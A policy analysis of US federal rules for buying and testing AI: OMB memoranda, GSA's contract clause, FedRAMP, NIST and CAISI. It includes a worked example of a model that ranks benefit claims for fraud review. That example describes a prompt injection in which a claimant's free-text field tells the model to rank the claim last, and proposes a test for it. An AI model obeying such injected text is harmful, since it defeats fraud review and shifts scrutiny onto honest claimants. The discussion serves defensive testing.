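OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) covers AI contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 and older contracts that an agency has extended since then. When agencies compare offers, they must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must also let them keep testing after the purchase.

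For its independent evaluations, the agency has to choose its own test data, which must closely resemble the data in actual use. The vendor should not have access to this data, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test. The vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs. The agency can instead let the vendor run the test, but should then get enough detail to verify or repeat the result if practicable.

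OMB does not require agencies to publish their test results. Under M-25-22, a contract must not stop an agency from sharing them internally, but the memo includes no similar protection for sharing them with other agencies. Several agencies might therefore test the same model on similar work without seeing each other's findings.

After a poor result, an agency can choose another vendor or stop using the system, but M-25-22 sets no fixed penalty. OMB encourages contracts that require a vendor to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one fails. It also says agencies should consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features. These terms would fix much of what is wrong with FedRAMP's rule on replacing models, but an agency has to negotiate them.

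Common commercial products with embedded AI are exempt, but a chat app clearly isn't, because AI is its main purpose. It is less clear whether the Gemini features in Google Docs are exempt. In OMB's example, a word processor that uses AI to suggest text is probably exempt, but one that people use mainly for its AI is probably covered.

### Documents from vendors of language models

In December 2025, OMB added rules on what agencies must ask vendors for. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, implements a presidential order against "woke AI". The order requires language models in government to be truthful when users want facts, and politically neutral. The memorandum covers every language model that an agency buys, whatever the use, apart from those in national security systems. Each solicitation must request:

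- the acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

Of the documents M-26-04 lists, the system card is the most useful for judging a model's behaviour. FedRAMP does not require a provider to attach it to a change notice, so M-26-04 fills a gap. But an agency can receive every listed document and still learn little about accuracy, as GPT-5.4's system card shows.

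Depending on the planned use, an agency can ask for more, including scores for accuracy and honesty, the types of output that filters restrict, and the instructions in the system prompt. It can also ask a cloud provider what it has added to another company's model. OMB warns that a reseller may not have all this information, and that getting it then depends on whether the developer is willing to help. Any extra request should relate to the two principles. That is easy to show for a request about accuracy but harder for one about prompt injection, since M-26-04 mentions red teaming only as a way to look for bias.

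Under OMB memorandum M-26-04, agencies mainly obtain documents, and neither they nor the vendor has to run a new test. Agencies must make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### GSA's contract clause

GSA has written some of these ideas into a standard contract clause. According to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), it issued the final version on 28 September 2026, after drafts in March and June. The clause applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October. GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", a departure from its purchasing regulation that can take effect before formal rulemaking. It covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly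 into the model or comes out of it. An agency that buys a model under its own contract rather than through GSA may not have the clause.

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the clause requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and can suspend use of the model at any time. FedScoop describes no requirement to run these assessments or publish the results.

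MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes several provisions that go beyond FedRAMP. When a model takes intermediate steps, such as an agent's actions, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps and an audit trail. This would help an agency check an agent's own account of its work. Contractors have up to 72 hours to report a security incident, which is much longer than FedRAMP's Class D deadlines. But the GSA rule also covers incidents that might affect government data, and those that affect the availability of that data.

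GSA's new AI contracting clause relies on FedRAMP for data protection, generally limiting government data to FedRAMP-authorized services or agreed premises. Contractors must also check that certain subcontractors can handle the data, and Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists FedRAMP material as one kind of evidence they can use. This is a sound use of an authorization because the check concerns data handling. Contractors remain responsible for meeting the clause even when another company controls the model.

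The March draft would have restricted misuse safeguards. *GSA's New AI Clause* (Mondaq) quotes the draft's provision that a model "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the vendor's discretionary policies, and compares it to the Defense Department's demands in its dispute with Anthropic. GSA has rewritten the clause twice since. A vendor should check the final text for any remaining limit on refusals before it promises an agency that its safeguards will stay in place.

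### NIST's overlays and CAISI

In August 2025, NIST proposed control overlays for AI systems. An overlay adapts the general catalogue of controls to one kind of system. NIST planned overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. One could, for example, explain how the control on input validation applies to a hostile prompt.

An overlay would bind a cloud provider only if FedRAMP added it to the baseline or an agency used it in its ATO. NIST proposed to build the overlays around confidentiality, integrity and availability, so they would do little about factual accuracy. An agency that wants to use one should first check whether NIST has finished it, because an assessor will give a draft less weight.

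The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, tests models directly, with developers cooperating voluntarily. It has concentrated on national security risks, such as models helping with hacking or biological weapons, more than on how well models do routine work such as summarizing case files. CAISI has published some evaluations, including one of China's DeepSeek models in 2025, and developers mention others in their system cards. Under FedRAMP's rules, certification does not depend on CAISI's results.

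Other government work on advanced models is less open. In *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, Tucker (2026) reported in August on a new process that could influence how advanced AI is developed and used. Many of its details were still confidential. Tests of dangerous capabilities may need to be secret, but an agency cannot base a decision on results it is not allowed to read.

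### Coverage by property

In the table, "required" means someone must test the property or provide evidence about it. "Optional" means the instrument permits or encourages such testing or evidence, or could reasonably include it. The entries for NIST's overlays follow the 2025 proposal.

| Property | FedRAMP Class D | Agency ATO | M-25-21 (high-impact uses) | M-25-22 | M-26-04 | GSA clause | NIST overlays | CAISI |
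|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | required | required | required | required | absent | required | optional | absent |
| Injection resistance | optional | optional | optional | optional | absent | optional | optional | optional |
| Misuse safeguards | absent | optional | optional | optional | required | optional | absent | optional |
| Accuracy | absent | optional | required | required | optional | optional | absent | optional |
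| Alignment | absent | optional | optional | optional | optional | optional | absent | optional |

No instrument clearly requires a test of injection resistance or alignment. M-25-21 comes close to requiring one for injection, because OMB lists deliberate manipulation of a model among the risks of using AI, but it doesn't specify a test. M-26-04's requirement for misuse safeguards is weak. The vendor has to supply its acceptable use policy, which states what the vendor prohibits but not how well its filters work.

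Accuracy has the best coverage after data protection, but M-25-21 requires accuracy tests only for high-impact uses, and M-25-22 requires them only as far as practicable. An agency that adds a model to an older contract for low-impact work may have no duty to test its accuracy.

### Whether an agency may ask for more

Since so much is optional, an agency may want to demand test results from its provider, but FedRAMP limits such demands. Its May draft barred agencies from placing "additional security requirements" on a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate found a demonstrable need.

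The final rule is broader. It keeps the heading "No Additional Security Requirements", but it bars agencies from requiring "additional information or materials" beyond those FedRAMP requires. An agency with a demonstrable need is still exempt, but it must now notify FedRAMP when it uses the exception. A separate rule requires agencies to notify FedRAMP even after only requesting extra material. General questions about the certification data don't count as extra requirements.

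The draft would probably have allowed most requests for jailbreak or accuracy results, because FedRAMP does not consider prohibited text or a false summary a security failure by itself. A request for jailbreak tests would count as a security requirement if its purpose was to find out whether a user could extract someone else's documents. A request for prompt injection tests would usually count, because an injection can expose agency data.

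The final text no longer depends on that distinction. Read literally, it restricts demands for jailbreak results, accuracy results and even a system card that FedRAMP doesn't require. But M-26-04 tells agencies to request system cards, and M-25-22 tells them to secure the right to test. FedRAMP describes its agency rules as a summary of the FedRAMP statute and OMB's 2024 memorandum, so they are very unlikely to override duties that OMB imposed elsewhere.

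The narrower reading is more convincing because FedRAMP links the rule to the presumption of adequacy, which Young applied only to the security assessment. Her memorandum also preserves agency heads' authority to decide their own security needs, and lets an agency set the presumption aside if the package is "wholly or substantially deficient" for its authorization. On this reading, an agency can ask for accuracy results and ordinary jailbreak results without showing a special need, but would need to show one before requiring new injection tests. A provider could still quote the literal text to refuse, so FedRAMP should put the word "security" back.

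An agency can avoid most of the dispute. It can ask whether the last penetration test included hostile prompts, because that question concerns existing certification data. It can put its other requests in the solicitation and cite the OMB memoranda. If the provider objects, the agency's duty to test a high-impact use strongly supports a claim of demonstrable need, and notifying FedRAMP takes little effort.

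The agency can also run the tests itself, which requires no extra documents from the provider. It should tell the provider first, since a few hundred jailbreak attempts could look like abuse and get its account suspended.

Contract terms on model changes could cause a similar dispute. Agencies must allow certified services "to follow FedRAMP rules", and those rules let a provider report an adaptive change after making it. A provider might cite this against an agency's request for advance notice. The provider can still agree to give more notice than FedRAMP requires, and M-25-22 tells agencies to consider asking for it.

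### Ranking benefit claims for fraud review

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a month and its investigators have time to review 2,000. The agency wants a hosted model in a Class D service to read all the claims and rank them by likelihood of fraud. Investigators would review the top 2,000.

The agency first has to decide whether the use is high-impact. OMB's list of high-impact uses includes detecting fraudulent use of government services, if the model's output is a principal basis for a decision or action. The agency might argue that the output isn't a principal basis, because an investigator reads the whole file before deciding that anyone committed fraud.

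The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages federal employment policy, has accepted a similar argument for hiring. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM generally does not treat AI output as a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record. If the official just approves the output, the use is high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes the memo as an effort to expand AI use, so OPM may have had a reason to define high-impact uses narrowly.

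Even on OPM's reading, the claims tool should probably count as high-impact. Investigators base a finding of fraud on the file, but the tool's ranking determines whom they investigate, and nobody compares the top 2,000 files with the other 98,000. If a review delays payment by a month, the ranking has a significant effect on an honest claimant before any investigator opens the file. If the agency still decides the use is not high-impact, an official has to explain why in writing to the chief AI officer.

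The agency then needs documents from several places.

| Source | Documents | What they help the agency judge |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP package | Security Decision Record, independent assessor's findings, secure configuration guide, notices of changes | whether the service protects the claims data |
| Vendor, under M-26-04 | acceptable use policy, model or system card, user guides, contact for reporting bad answers | whether the vendor allows this use, and what faults the developer found |
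| Vendor, if the agency asks | accuracy and bias results, details of filters and system prompts | how the model behaved in the vendor's own tests |
| The agency itself | ATO for the ranking system | whether to accept the security risk of the whole system |
| The agency itself | test results on its own claims, impact assessment, independent review, signed acceptance of the AI risk | whether the ranking works and is fair enough to use |
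| The agency itself | monitoring plan, staff training, human review and appeals, inventory entry | how to find and correct mistakes after launch |

The FedRAMP package saves the agency much security work but contains nothing about whether the model can recognize a fraudulent claim. The developer's system card is unlikely to help much either, because a general test of factual error doesn't measure how well a model ranks benefit claims.

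The agency therefore has to build its own test. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 claims are fraudulent and the model puts 600 of them in its top 2,000. A random selection of 2,000 would contain about 20 fraudulent claims, so the model finds 30 times as many as chance would. It still misses 400 fraudulent claims and sends 1,400 honest people to investigators.

The agency also needs to know who those 1,400 people are. They make up about 1.4% of the 99,000 honest claimants. Suppose 10,000 of the honest claimants filed with an interpreter's help, and the model flags 420 of them, or 4.2%. It flags the other 980 from the remaining 89,000, or about 1.1%. An honest person who used an interpreter is almost four times as likely to face an investigation as one who did not. The agency would have to find out why and consider whether the difference is lawful, even though the overall result looks good.

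Past cases may not provide reliable answers for this test because investigators found fraud only where they looked, so the old records will count some undetected fraud as honest. The agency could have investigators fully review a random sample, but 2,000 claims would include only about 20 fraudulent ones, so its estimate of how much fraud the model misses would be rough.

Fraudsters also have a reason to manipulate the ranking. A claimant could write in a free-text field that an official has already verified the claim and the model should rank it last. The agency can test whether this works by adding such sentences to known fraudulent claims and counting how many drop out of the top 2,000. M-25-21 does not expressly require this test, but an agency that skipped it would have little idea whether the tool works against people trying to beat it.

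The agency could start with a pilot, which would exempt it from the minimum practices. People must be able to opt out of a pilot when possible, but the agency would probably argue that it isn't possible here because anyone planning fraud would opt out. It could reduce the harm by running the model without acting on the ranking, then comparing the ranking with what investigators find on their own.

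Much of this evidence might no longer apply if the provider changed the model. If the provider gave notice ten business days after the change, the agency might by then have ranked nearly 50,000 claims with a model it had never tested. The contract should therefore require advance notice, and preferably let the agency keep using the old version until it has repeated its tests on the new one.

### Whether agencies carry out the tests

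Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply M-25-21's minimum practices to their high-impact uses or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done. The results were mixed:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage.
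- NASA told reporters that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.
- The State Department listed no appeals process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.
- The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory as not high-impact, which exempted them from the practices.
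- The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories.

Some of these agencies may have caught up since April. The reclassifications may also have been correct, since a general office assistant is often not a principal basis for any decision. But reclassifying a use is much easier than testing it, and the agency itself decides whether to reclassify. OMB's 2025 figures also show that agencies differ widely in how many uses they call high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses that year, at every stage from planning to retirement.

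FedScoop relied on inventories and agencies' own statements, which can show that an agency filled in a field about testing but not whether the test was good. An inspector general or the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, could examine the test records. According to the legal publication Lawfare, GAO has reported that agencies are increasingly using language models, including to deliver benefits and services. For a tool that ranks benefit claims, auditors would need to see which claims the agency tested it on, how many errors the agency found, and whether it repeated the test after the provider changed the model.
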